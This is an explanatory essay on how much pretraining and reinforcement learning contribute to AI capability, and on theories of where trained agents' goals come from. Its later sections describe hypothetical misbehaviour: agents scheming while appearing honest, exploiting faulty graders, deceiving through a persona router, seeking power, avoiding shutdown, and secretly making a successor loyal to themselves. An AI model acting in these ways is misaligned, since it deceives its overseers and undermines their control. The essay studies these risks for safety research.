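Microsoft describes the model as trained "from scratch", meaning that it didn't learn from the outputs of other companies' models and had seen no examples of long machine reasoning before RL. The RL itself did not start from scratch, because the model had already been trained to predict more than 33 trillion tokens. According to Microsoft AI, the two training stages before RL gave the model broad knowledge but did not determine how it should behave or solve long tasks.

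Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says that this figure includes RL, although a commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Outsiders had generally guessed much higher. For instance, extending the growth trend of the past decade gave about 2 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest run of 2026. Estimates of how a company divides its compute are likely to be even less accurate, since they start from guessed totals like this one.

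### How much of the compute goes to RL

DeepSeek has published enough data to compare its post-training compute with its pretraining compute. It reported in December 2024 that pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.66 million GPU-hours and post-training took about 5,000, or 0.2% as much. DeepSeek then built R1 on the same base model. Figures it published in September 2025 put that whole project, including R1-Zero, at 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5.5% of the pretraining time. In December 2025, it reported a post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

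Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported a much higher ratio in February 2026. It said that training its agent Composer 1.5 with RL had taken more compute than pretraining the base model.

The four figures rise steeply, but they don't all measure the same thing. DeepSeek's post-training includes some imitation of example answers as well as RL. Its GPU-hours also overstate RL's share of the arithmetic, because a chip usually does fewer operations per second when generating a response one token at a time than when processing a finished text. Cursor gave no absolute amounts, so its ratio could reflect a very large RL run or a base model trained with little compute. For most other leading models, any ratio people cite is an inference.

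A stage's share of compute is also a poor measure of how much the model learned in it. RL uses most of its compute to generate attempts, and a long attempt may earn a single bit of reward. Generating 32 attempts at each problem instead of eight roughly quadruples the compute used for RL, but the model doesn't learn four times as much. If a developer spent 90% of its compute on problems that the model never solves, the model would learn nothing from them with the usual methods.

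A small share of compute can also matter a great deal. R1-Zero's RL training took about 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A developer who divides a budget sensibly compares what the next GPU-hour would achieve in each stage. If it splits its compute evenly, it probably expects another hour to be about equally useful in either stage, though the first million hours of pretraining may have been indispensable. For the chess models of Shen and colleagues, the best split moved towards RL as the budget grew because additional compute became more useful there than in pretraining.

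### Human examples where exploration fails

Compute shares also don't show how much human work goes into the RL stage. If a base model almost never uses a debugger properly, RL on debugging tasks will produce almost nothing but failures. One remedy is mid-training, in which the developer adds documents of people doing this kind of work, so that once RL begins, the model has some successful attempts that RL can reinforce. In the terms of the theorems, the examples increase coverage, so RL needs fewer attempts.

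Mid-training uses a lot of data. Microsoft used about 12% as much data for mid-training as for pretraining, and Microsoft AI says mid-training is meant to build a foundation for RL on reasoning.

The other remedy is to design the tasks. An *RL environment* for a language-model agent consists of a task, the software in which the agent works and a program that grades the result. Many programming environments start from a bug that someone has already fixed. The agent receives the code as it was before the fix, and the grader runs tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. The agent doesn't see the human fix, but its existence shows that the task is possible. If every attempt fails, the developer can train the model to imitate the fix, or give the model part of it as a hint.

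Developers build some environments and buy others from specialist firms, whose staff often include experts in the relevant work. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says the company now has thousands of them. RL will reinforce any shortcut that a grader accepts, and the same report says Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents in which models acted against their developers' intentions.

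An accountant who designs a bookkeeping task, sets its difficulty and decides what earns partial credit is doing the same job as the researchers who wrote DreamerV3's list of 12 Minecraft milestones. Even if RL makes up a very high share of a model's training, people may still have shaped it a lot, through the environments they design as well as the text they write.

### The perplexity debate

In November 2026 OpenAI released unusual evidence about how much pretraining contributes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may advance, and proposed a measure of how well a model predicts data as one basis for those limits.

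The measure is *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, which is the average penalty per token in next-token prediction, calculated with natural logarithms (−ln p) instead of in bits (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). Lower is better. OpenAI measured it on internal code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

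These small differences multiply over a text. A log-perplexity of 0.91 is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 40%, and 0.76 to giving it 47%. Over 100 tokens, the second model gives the human-written text about three million times the probability that the first does. This ratio differs somewhat from the coverage coefficient, because it concerns one exact text and a task usually has many acceptable answers. But it suggests how a modest gain in prediction could make long solutions likely enough for RL to reinforce.

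Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the 13 released values for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. On that reading, RL produced most of the progress for three years, and pretraining caught up in 2026.

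There are more ordinary explanations of the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would make the jump a recovery that doesn't predict future progress. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Another objection is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. The objection about code now looks less serious. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured 19 openly available reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, and found that the type of text made little difference to the results. That doesn't rule out a problem with OpenAI's test set, which the company admits is small.

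*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a December reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, calls the measure an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on RL. Faisal gives the figures behind the argument. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

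| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four, but o1 and o3 were more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet likewise scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. The first three OpenAI models had almost equal losses, which suggests that they share a base model or have very similar ones, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If they do, the comparison nearly holds pretraining fixed while varying the training that follows.

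The gain from 127 to 149 still doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Reasoning models also spend far more compute on each answer, and Epoch AI points out that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Part of the gain may therefore depend on having enough inference compute, attempts or tools to use what the models learned through RL, though they also learned to use those resources well through RL.

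The timing of recent progress is some further evidence for RL. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in a running thread that OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup could be the same change happening later. Others attribute it to AI tools that help with AI research, and we can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

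Ivanov tried to separate the contributions statistically. Among the 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability rose by 6.9 points a year with log-perplexity held constant, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction. These other sources include RL, imitation of stronger models and longer answers. Ivanov doubts that the same proportion applies to the leading companies.

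Pachocki and Kaplan disagree more about what to measure than about how training works. Neither proposes skipping pretraining, and every model in Kaplan's comparison was heavily pretrained. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, developers would still need pretraining but would no longer need to improve it. This is a forecast, but it is consistent with the experiments in which RL trains a model to combine steps it already knows into long solutions.

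### The bet against human data

A few prominent researchers are betting that the best agents will not start from human text. They include David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the four people who proposed that reward is enough. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in 2026 to build systems that learn without human data. Sutton is pursuing a similar aim with Khurram Javed at Oak Lab.

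Silver and Sutton argue in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that a learner that imitates human data will run out of material, because the data contains what people already know. An agent that learns from its own actions, they say, produces better data as it improves. Their best precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had started from human games.

At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumes in its own accounts, the $1.1 billion would rent 550 million GPU-hours, about 200 times what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. But extra compute helps very little on a task that gives no sign of progress. For example, if a combination lock has ten positions per turn and gives no feedback until it opens, 200 times as many attempts would be enough only for combinations a little over two turns longer.

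Success will therefore depend on finding informative rewards outside games. Sutton's proposed OaK ("options and knowledge") architecture is one idea for how to do this. The agent invents subproblems, learns a behaviour that solves each one, learns to predict what those behaviours lead to, and plans with the predictions. These subproblems could supply informative rewards, as a list of milestones did in Minecraft, without a person having to write the list. The difficulty is that an agent can invent endless useless subproblems, and it has to recognise the useful ones before it has ever reached the goal.

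Large investments show that some well-informed people expect the approach to work. Given Silver's record, that expectation deserves some weight, but it doesn't establish that the approach works. If it does work, it will also affect what such agents want, since they would have had no human characters to imitate.

### Can a language model discover anything new?

Silver has reportedly said that language models cannot discover anything new. The mathematics of 2026 is a good test of this claim, because the training text can't have contained a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved.

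Silver's claim is false if taken literally. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month by Understanding AI, reported that he had found the proof with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release.

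The discovery could be credited to Alpöge, who guided the approach at least until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The faster algorithm for 3-SAT is a clearer case, because Anthropic reports that its model found the core of it without human input. OpenAI's solution of the forced Navier–Stokes problem is harder to use as evidence. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

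A narrower version of Silver's claim may still be true. All these systems started from problems and definitions that people had written down. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a new result within an existing subject, so someone who thinks real discovery means inventing the subject could still doubt that these systems can do it. We could test this by training a model only on texts from before 1900 and asking it to explain the experiments that led to relativity. Silver may also have meant that prediction alone discovers nothing. The proofs don't contradict that, because the models that produced them also had extensive RL training.

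The proofs are close to the strongest possible evidence for the combined route of pretraining followed by RL. They show that a model that starts from human text can make discoveries that go beyond it. They also fit the earlier account of coverage. A pretrained model has learned which constructions mathematicians find useful, RL makes it reliable over long arguments, and a proof checker rejects failed attempts, so the model can keep trying. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century, and needed only one success.

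gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that those agents used GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. If that is right, better prediction and better mathematics arrived together, although a single coincidence in time can't show how much of the credit belongs to pretraining.

The proofs provide almost no evidence about RL from scratch. A system that had only Lean's axioms and a checker might eventually develop its own mathematics, but nobody knows how long that would take. Even AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that Silver helped build and that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned from human-written proofs before its RL began. The new results do weaken the main reason for leaving out human data. If a model can start from human knowledge and still go beyond it, giving up that knowledge makes most sense in fields where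 people know little or where what they have written is misleading.

### The comparison nobody has run

Measuring what pretraining contributes at the frontier would require spending a leading model's full budget on RL from a random network, with equally good engineers and environments, and comparing the results. No one has run this experiment, which would be very expensive and would probably produce a model that can't write a sentence.

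The existing comparisons can't replace it. Kaplan's and Ivanov's figures cover models that already predict very well. OpenAI's chart covers log-perplexities of about 0.99 and below, whereas an untrained network that spreads its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of about 12.2. Extending a line fitted to the trained models as far as the untrained network would be meaningless.

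Every leading developer pretrains, which is still good evidence about cost. These companies compete hard, and one that could skip pretraining and still build equally capable models would save a great deal of money. But they also have a decade of tools and experience built around text, which is cheap and plentiful, so they would probably keep pretraining even if training from scratch were only a little worse. We can infer from their behaviour which method they expect to be cheaper now, but not by how much.

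If one of the new laboratories produces a capable general agent, it would show that learning without human data is feasible, provided that no language model wrote the agent's environments or graded its work. Language models are trained on human text, so an agent that relied on one would be learning from human data indirectly.

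## Arguments from how agents are trained to what they want

Nobody has yet built a capable general agent without human data. That fact invites an argument about what AI agents will want:

1. Learning from reward alone can't produce general ability with the data and compute that anyone could supply.
2. Developers of capable agents therefore begin by training a network to imitate people, mainly through their writing.
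3. To predict what people write, the network learns to simulate human characters, including their aims.
4. The finished agent's goals therefore come from those human-like characters.

The first step holds for tasks that resemble the silent lock, unless someone finds a way to supply more informative rewards. The second fits current practice but doesn't strictly follow from the first, because a network can also learn by predicting things unrelated to people, as DreamerV3 did with its view of Minecraft. It would then learn how its world works without learning any characters. The third is plausible because it is hard to continue a story without some idea of what each character wants.

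The fourth step is the weakest, because where an ability came from doesn't determine what an agent uses it for. A chemist who learned all their chemistry from textbooks by kind and careful people can still use it to make poison.

### How little information it takes to choose a goal

Teaching an agent everything through rewards would take billions of episodes, but choosing among aims that a network can already simulate takes very few. Picking one character out of a million equally likely ones takes 20 bits of information. In principle, 20 episodes could provide this if the agent passes half of them, and about 250 could if it passes 1%. Each step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training included more than 250 episodes.

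The chosen aim needn't be human-like either, because human text can supply the concepts for a goal that no human has. A network trained on text about exams, software tests and paperclip-making machines can represent "get the highest score" about as easily as "be kind".

But 20 bits are enough only if they help distinguish between the possible characters. Suppose one character is always honest and another is honest only when someone might be checking. If the developers check every training episode, both characters behave identically and earn the same rewards, so no number of episodes can tell them apart.

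A simple model of RL makes this more precise. Suppose that in each round the network trains only on its own successful attempts, as in the parity calculation of Tsilivis and colleagues. If characters A and B succeed at rates s_A and s_B, then

odds of A against B after n rounds = starting odds × (s_A / s_B)ⁿ

Suppose the network initially makes 100 honest attempts for every dishonest one. If the dishonest attempts succeed 10% more often, the two kinds become equally common after about 49 rounds. If both succeed equally often, the ratio stays at 100 to one, apart from random drift.

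In this model, an agent's goals depend on how likely pretraining made each candidate character and how much reward each one earns. Researchers disagree about which of these matters more, and whether RL is well described as selecting among characters.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), makes the fullest case for the fourth step. Building on earlier writers, it claims that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many *personas*, modelled on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. It also claims that post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, which is mostly what users interact with. The Assistant differs from the network that simulates it, much as a character in a novel differs from the author. On this view, it makes sense to ask what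 the Assistant wants even if it makes no sense to ask what the network wants.

The theory predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, but praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. Similarly, writing insecure code that nobody asked for suggests malice, while writing the same code on request suggests only obedience.

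A strict version of the theory treats training as Bayesian updating. If a helpful character would give a certain answer 60% of the time and a surly one 30% of the time, training on one example of that answer doubles the odds of the helpful character over the surly one. Twenty such examples multiply the odds by about a million. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, partly because post-trained models contain a few internal features that their base models lack.

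The rule alone does not give a definite prediction. Careless programmers probably write far more insecure code than malicious ones do, so a supporter of the rule could have explained either a careless or a malicious Assistant after the fact. Predicting the result in advance requires an estimate of the probability the base model assigns to each kind of character.

A human-like goal can still be harmful, since human text depicts many swindlers, tyrants and murderous computers. But the theory implies that a dangerous Assistant would have familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which people know how to look for. Marks and colleagues therefore favour adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text.

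They are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant explains, and describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an *operating system*, a neutral simulator with no aims of its own. At the other end, it is a *shoggoth* (named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction) with alien goals, which wears the Assistant as a mask that it could take off.

The *router* falls between these. It is a simple learned mechanism for choosing which persona to simulate. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, and it learns to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. The system then pursues engagement even though none of its personas cares about it. A router could also make the system deceptive without any persona lying. If developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might answer questions about them by simulating a persona whose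 knowledge ends in 2020. That persona doesn't know the results, but the system does and is withholding them.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that personas account for most goal-directed behaviour. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has, which is what the pass@k experiments test. Second, pretraining has already built a flexible model of agents with many different goals, so adapting it is probably easier for the training process than building a new agent. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes instead of growing a second set. But the comparison also shows that a reused structure can end up working very differently from the original, since a whale's flipper contains the bones of a hand but can't hold anything.

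Both reasons depend on pretraining. A randomly initialised network that learns Go through RL has no personas to adapt, so Marks and colleagues call whatever agency it acquires "necessarily shoggoth-like". RL can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona, but nobody knows whether it also does so in a network that already has many personas. Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, though they add that the theory didn't seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They work with these models, so their impression is an informed one, but they offer no measurement to support it.

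*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts the theory but still expects it to fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. Human text contains no real examples of a kind superintelligence, so RL would have to extend the Assistant's character into unfamiliar territory. People who wanted to become wiser would not choose to be endlessly rewarded and punished over programming problems, so the resulting AI may not share the values they would have grown into. One commenter replied that there is no threshold at which a model drops its character and starts predicting how a superintelligence would behave, and that traits reinforced throughout training should persist, including any bad ones that had stayed hidden. Another pointed out that there are no examples of kind superhuman people either, so enhancing human intelligence could raise the same problem.

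*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* (2026) suggests that weak RL may select personas, while strong RL produces models that the persona account no longer describes. Its main evidence is that heavy RL can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read. But this is better evidence about how a model thinks than about what it wants. R1-Zero, for example, sometimes switched languages mid-solution while still trying to solve the problem in the prompt.

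### Why pure imitation may be safe

A simpler argument applies to systems that only imitate people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would let humanity die out if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Better training makes an imitator harder to tell apart from people, so it should make this outcome less likely.

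Most of the paper answers arguments that some part of an advanced imitator could take over. One argument is that an imitator has to simulate human planning, so it contains a planner that could plan to seize power. Cohen and Hutter reply that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. For example, an imitator might work out which emails a manager would send to get computers built without sending those emails itself.

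Another argument is that a hidden agent inside the network could imitate people well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter reply that such an agent would contribute only by not interfering with the rest of the network. An inert component would do equally well, so they expect that training would tend to replace the agent with something simpler or more useful. They acknowledge that this reply isn't conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network.

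Their main argument is convincing for an imitation of one person in ordinary circumstances, but less convincing for a million copies of that person working day and night at high speed, because we have no record of what people do in that position. Language models also imitate fiction, including stories in which machines conquer the world. But as Cohen and Hutter note, a novelist can describe such a conquest without knowing how to carry one out, and a good imitator of novelists would have the same limitation.

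The greater difficulty is that today's leading agents are not pure imitators. Cohen and Hutter explicitly exclude RL agents and long-term planners from their argument, and both worked on a later paper that shows why even a little RL matters. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examined the common practice of penalising a model during RL for moving away from its base model. The penalty is usually based on the *KL divergence*:

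KL = average of log₂ (π(behaviour) / π_ref(behaviour))

Here π is the new policy, π_ref is the base model, and the average is over what the new policy does. If the new policy always does something that the base model does one time in 1,000, the divergence is about 10 bits.

Cohen and colleagues considered an ideal imitator that gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff induction does. For every program that describes the human demonstrators, there is a slightly longer one that describes people who behave the same way until some unprecedented event and then pursue near-maximal reward. The extra instructions must specify the event, the reward, how much of it to aim for and a way to search for a suitable policy. If they take 100 bits, the longer program has about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the shorter one. Data from before the event can't reduce that ratio, because the two programs make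 the same predictions until then.

After the event, an RL agent can therefore adopt a policy with near-maximal reward using about 100 bits in total, even if the demonstrators would never have behaved that way. Adding demonstrations reduces this problem extremely slowly, because there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

Real language models are far from this ideal, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. In a small test, though, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in conversations with the language model Mixtral and rewarded it for positive replies from the student. With a limit of about 29 bits for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say almost nothing, because it got a steady, middling reward when neither side spoke.

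### Two sources of competence

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, agrees that imitation is fairly safe but expects it to matter less and less. He argues that random actions would almost never achieve something impressive, such as founding a successful company, so something must explain how an AI finds the right ones. In his view, only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it uses *consequentialism*, which here means that it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them.

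RL and planning algorithms belong to the second kind. Byrnes calls them ruthless by default because they find whatever satisfies the objective. For example, an agent that loses reward when someone catches it lying learns to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes thinks today's language models get almost all their ability from imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he illustrates this with rough guesses about a model's chance of writing a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ for a random network, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RL on human or AI feedback, and 30% after RL with verifiable rewards. On these numbers, pretraining supplies about 156 bits of improvement and the two kinds of RL about 8, which puts pretraining's share at 95%, though Byrnes gives it as 99%. The 8 bits from RL could still make a large difference to what the model does with its abilities.

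Byrnes's own account of RL depends on such small differences. He distinguishes nice behaviour that stays nice from nice behaviour that turns into betrayal when an opportunity arises. Pretraining produces mostly the first kind, because nice behaviour in internet text seldom hides a plot. Human judges can't tell the two apart, so RL on human feedback leaves their ratio roughly unchanged. RL with verifiable rewards selects for success by any means the grader accepts, so he expects it to favour the treacherous kind. Better graders should reduce this effect, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

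Byrnes's larger argument is about the long run. He considers whether millions of language models, sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, could invent one new science after another, as people have done since 30,000 BC without anyone giving them training data. He argues that the models would need to keep updating their weights, because a model can't master whole new fields just by reading notes in its prompt. They would also need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, errors would accumulate, so they would need some test of success, and that test would act as an objective. Over the centuries, updates based on this objective would leave pretraining with almost no influence.

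He concludes that language models will either get far beyond human knowledge by becoming full consequentialists or never get that far, in which case some other kind of AI will. The proofs of 2026 show that language models with extensive RL can go beyond what people had managed within an existing subject. The proofs don't meet his standard, which is a long succession of new subjects developed without human help.

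Commenters on Byrnes's essay challenged several steps in its argument. One suggested that developers could keep training a model's character throughout, so that the character's influence never became negligible. The same commenter doubted that competence has only two sources, since people also learn from observations that merely surprise them. The commenter added that people interpret experience through their existing values, which often reinforces those values.

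Another commenter objected that a perfect imitator of people would also imitate how they invent things, and people invent things without being ruthless. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. It therefore couldn't apply that kind of learning to a field that doesn't exist yet. This claim about what language models can learn could turn out to be wrong if methods for learning on the job improve.

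A third exchange was about whether training selects for honesty. If chances to cheat are rare and overseers punish the cheating they catch, an agent that follows the rules may earn more reward than one that keeps looking for exceptions. The commenter argued that similar pressure made most humans decent, because people preferred allies they could trust. Byrnes answered that a sufficiently capable schemer can copy any honest behaviour that earns reward, so an honest agent can at best do equally well. He also thinks evolution made humans decent by giving our brains an unusual reward system, which AI developers don't know how to reproduce.

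If honest and scheming agents earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on how likely each was at the start. Byrnes himself thinks an honest agent is the more likely of the two after pretraining on human text. An agent trained from scratch would not have this advantage.

### Reward as selection and reward as goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training an agent on reward doesn't imply that it will want reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward without finishing the task or finish the task without getting the reward. For example, if an agent is rewarded for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward without eating it.

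The usual methods for training language models don't aim at this directly. In its simplest form, a policy gradient update is

change in weights ∝ reward × ∇ ln π(action | state)

where ∇ ln π is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. The reward sets how strongly training reinforces what the agent has just done. The agent doesn't have to observe the reward or have any concept of it. If it earns a reward for leaving a maze, training strengthens whatever led it out, which might be a preference for exits or a preference for the green door that happened to be there.

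Turner later added that the essay concerns *model-free* policy gradient methods, in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of the world. AIXI instead chooses each action by the reward it predicts. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* pointed out that the tree search in programs like AlphaGo also maximises reward directly. Some agents are therefore designed to pursue reward, but a language model may or may not learn to pursue it during training.

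That outcome is more likely for a pretrained model than for a simple maze-running agent, because the model's pretraining data describes tests, graders and rewards. If reasoning about what the grader will accept helps the model pass, policy gradients will reinforce that habit like any other.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) puts these possibilities into one framework. RL strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to rewarded behaviour, and very different motivations can lead to the same behaviour. An agent might write a working program because it wants the reward, because it cares about working programs, or because it has a long-term plan that requires it to look useful. All three motivations produce programs that pass the same tests and earn the same reward, so the result of training depends on which motivation was easier to learn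 or more likely to begin with.

These agents may behave differently only after training. If the tests are faulty, the agent that wants reward exploits them, the one that cares about working programs reports the fault, and the one with a plan does whatever keeps people's trust. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises that agents that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes later. It also acknowledges that the framework leaves out reflection, through which an agent might revise its motivations. A reader commented on *The behavioral selection model* that agents may keep learning after release, so training and deployment may not be clearly separate.

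*AI Goals Forecast*, published with the AI 2027 scenario of AI progress, lists several goals that a future agent might acquire. The agent might want reward or a high score, or things that were correlated with reward in training, including knowledge, power and resources, which are useful for almost any task. It might also have other goals, perhaps from its early training on internet text. *What goals will AIs have?* lists these possibilities too, along with a distorted version of the goals the agent's developers wrote down.

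AI 2027 describes a scenario in which an agent begins with a helpful, harmless and honest identity, and RL on long tasks gradually distorts it as RL overtakes pretraining in compute. The agent comes to understand "honest" in a way that allows convenient falsehoods. It also seeks resources for its tasks so often that it begins to want them for their own sake. AI 2027 is a forecast, so it is not evidence that this will happen. But the contrast between mask and shoggoth leaves out this possibility, that a human-like persona slowly turns into something else without a separate agent taking over.

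### What would follow from different training

The views differ most clearly in what they imply if RL from scratch becomes feasible for general agents, or if RL on pretrained models grows a hundredfold. Few of these authors discuss both changes directly, so some entries in the table extend their arguments.

| View | RL from scratch becomes feasible | RL on base models grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
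| Marks and colleagues | Agents have goals that don't come from any persona | Goals outside the Assistant become more likely, but the Assistant may remain a good guide |
| Cohen and Hutter | Capable long-term planners pose a serious extinction risk | The safety of imitation offers no assurance |
| Byrnes | Agents are ruthless unless someone invents a reward that makes them care about others | Scheming increases as success by any means counts for more |
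| Turner | Agents pursue whatever training reinforced, which need not be reward | The same, starting from motives learned in pretraining |
| Mallen and Shlegeris | Any motivation that earns high reward is possible, and human text favours none of them | Motivations that earn slightly more reward win, while ties depend on pretraining |
| AI 2027 | Reward, proxies for it and useful things such as power remain likely goals | The original identity becomes increasingly distorted |

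The views largely agree that an agent trained from scratch would have no human characters to draw on. Lacking them wouldn't by itself make an agent dangerous. AlphaGo Zero has no human-like character, but it can only choose moves on a Go board, and Byrnes is happy for ruthless programs to play chess or design chips. The concern is about general agents that act in the world. Byrnes says he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, relied on RL with verifiable rewards and got an agent that wasn't psychopathic. Companies such as Ineffable Intelligence may eventually make it possible to test something close to this prediction.

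The views differ more on a hundredfold increase in RL, and the amount of compute can't show which is right. Byrnes warns that RL can use far more compute than pretraining without making the effects of pretraining irrelevant. Even a hundred times as much RL as R1-Zero received would supply less than 1/50,000 as many bits as pretraining on 10 trillion tokens, but a few well-placed bits can change which aims an agent pursues.

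Whether agents with bad aims succeed more often on the training tasks matters more than the amount of RL. In the simple model of RL, an advantage of 10% per round would turn starting odds of a million to one against such agents into even odds in about 145 rounds. If bad aims bring no advantage, a hundred times as many rounds would leave the odds roughly as they were after pretraining. Developers can therefore influence the result by finding and fixing graders that reward cheating, whatever share of their compute goes to RL.

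## Experiments and observations on where goals come from

In the simple model of RL, an agent's aims depend on the starting odds of each character and the reward that character earns. Researchers can vary both. They have changed what a model reads about AI in pretraining, the examples it imitates afterwards, the behaviour they reward, and the instructions it is given when it behaves that way.

Two of the views already described make predictions about the results. On the *persona account*, an agent's aims come from characters it learned to imitate, while on the *selection account* they are whatever motives earned the most reward.

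### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most mentions of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

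The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. An action counts as *misaligned* if it goes against what the developers intend, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503.

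| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect even on questions they didn't cover, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. The bad documents had a small effect, and only on the questions they covered, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains many descriptions of machines behaving badly.

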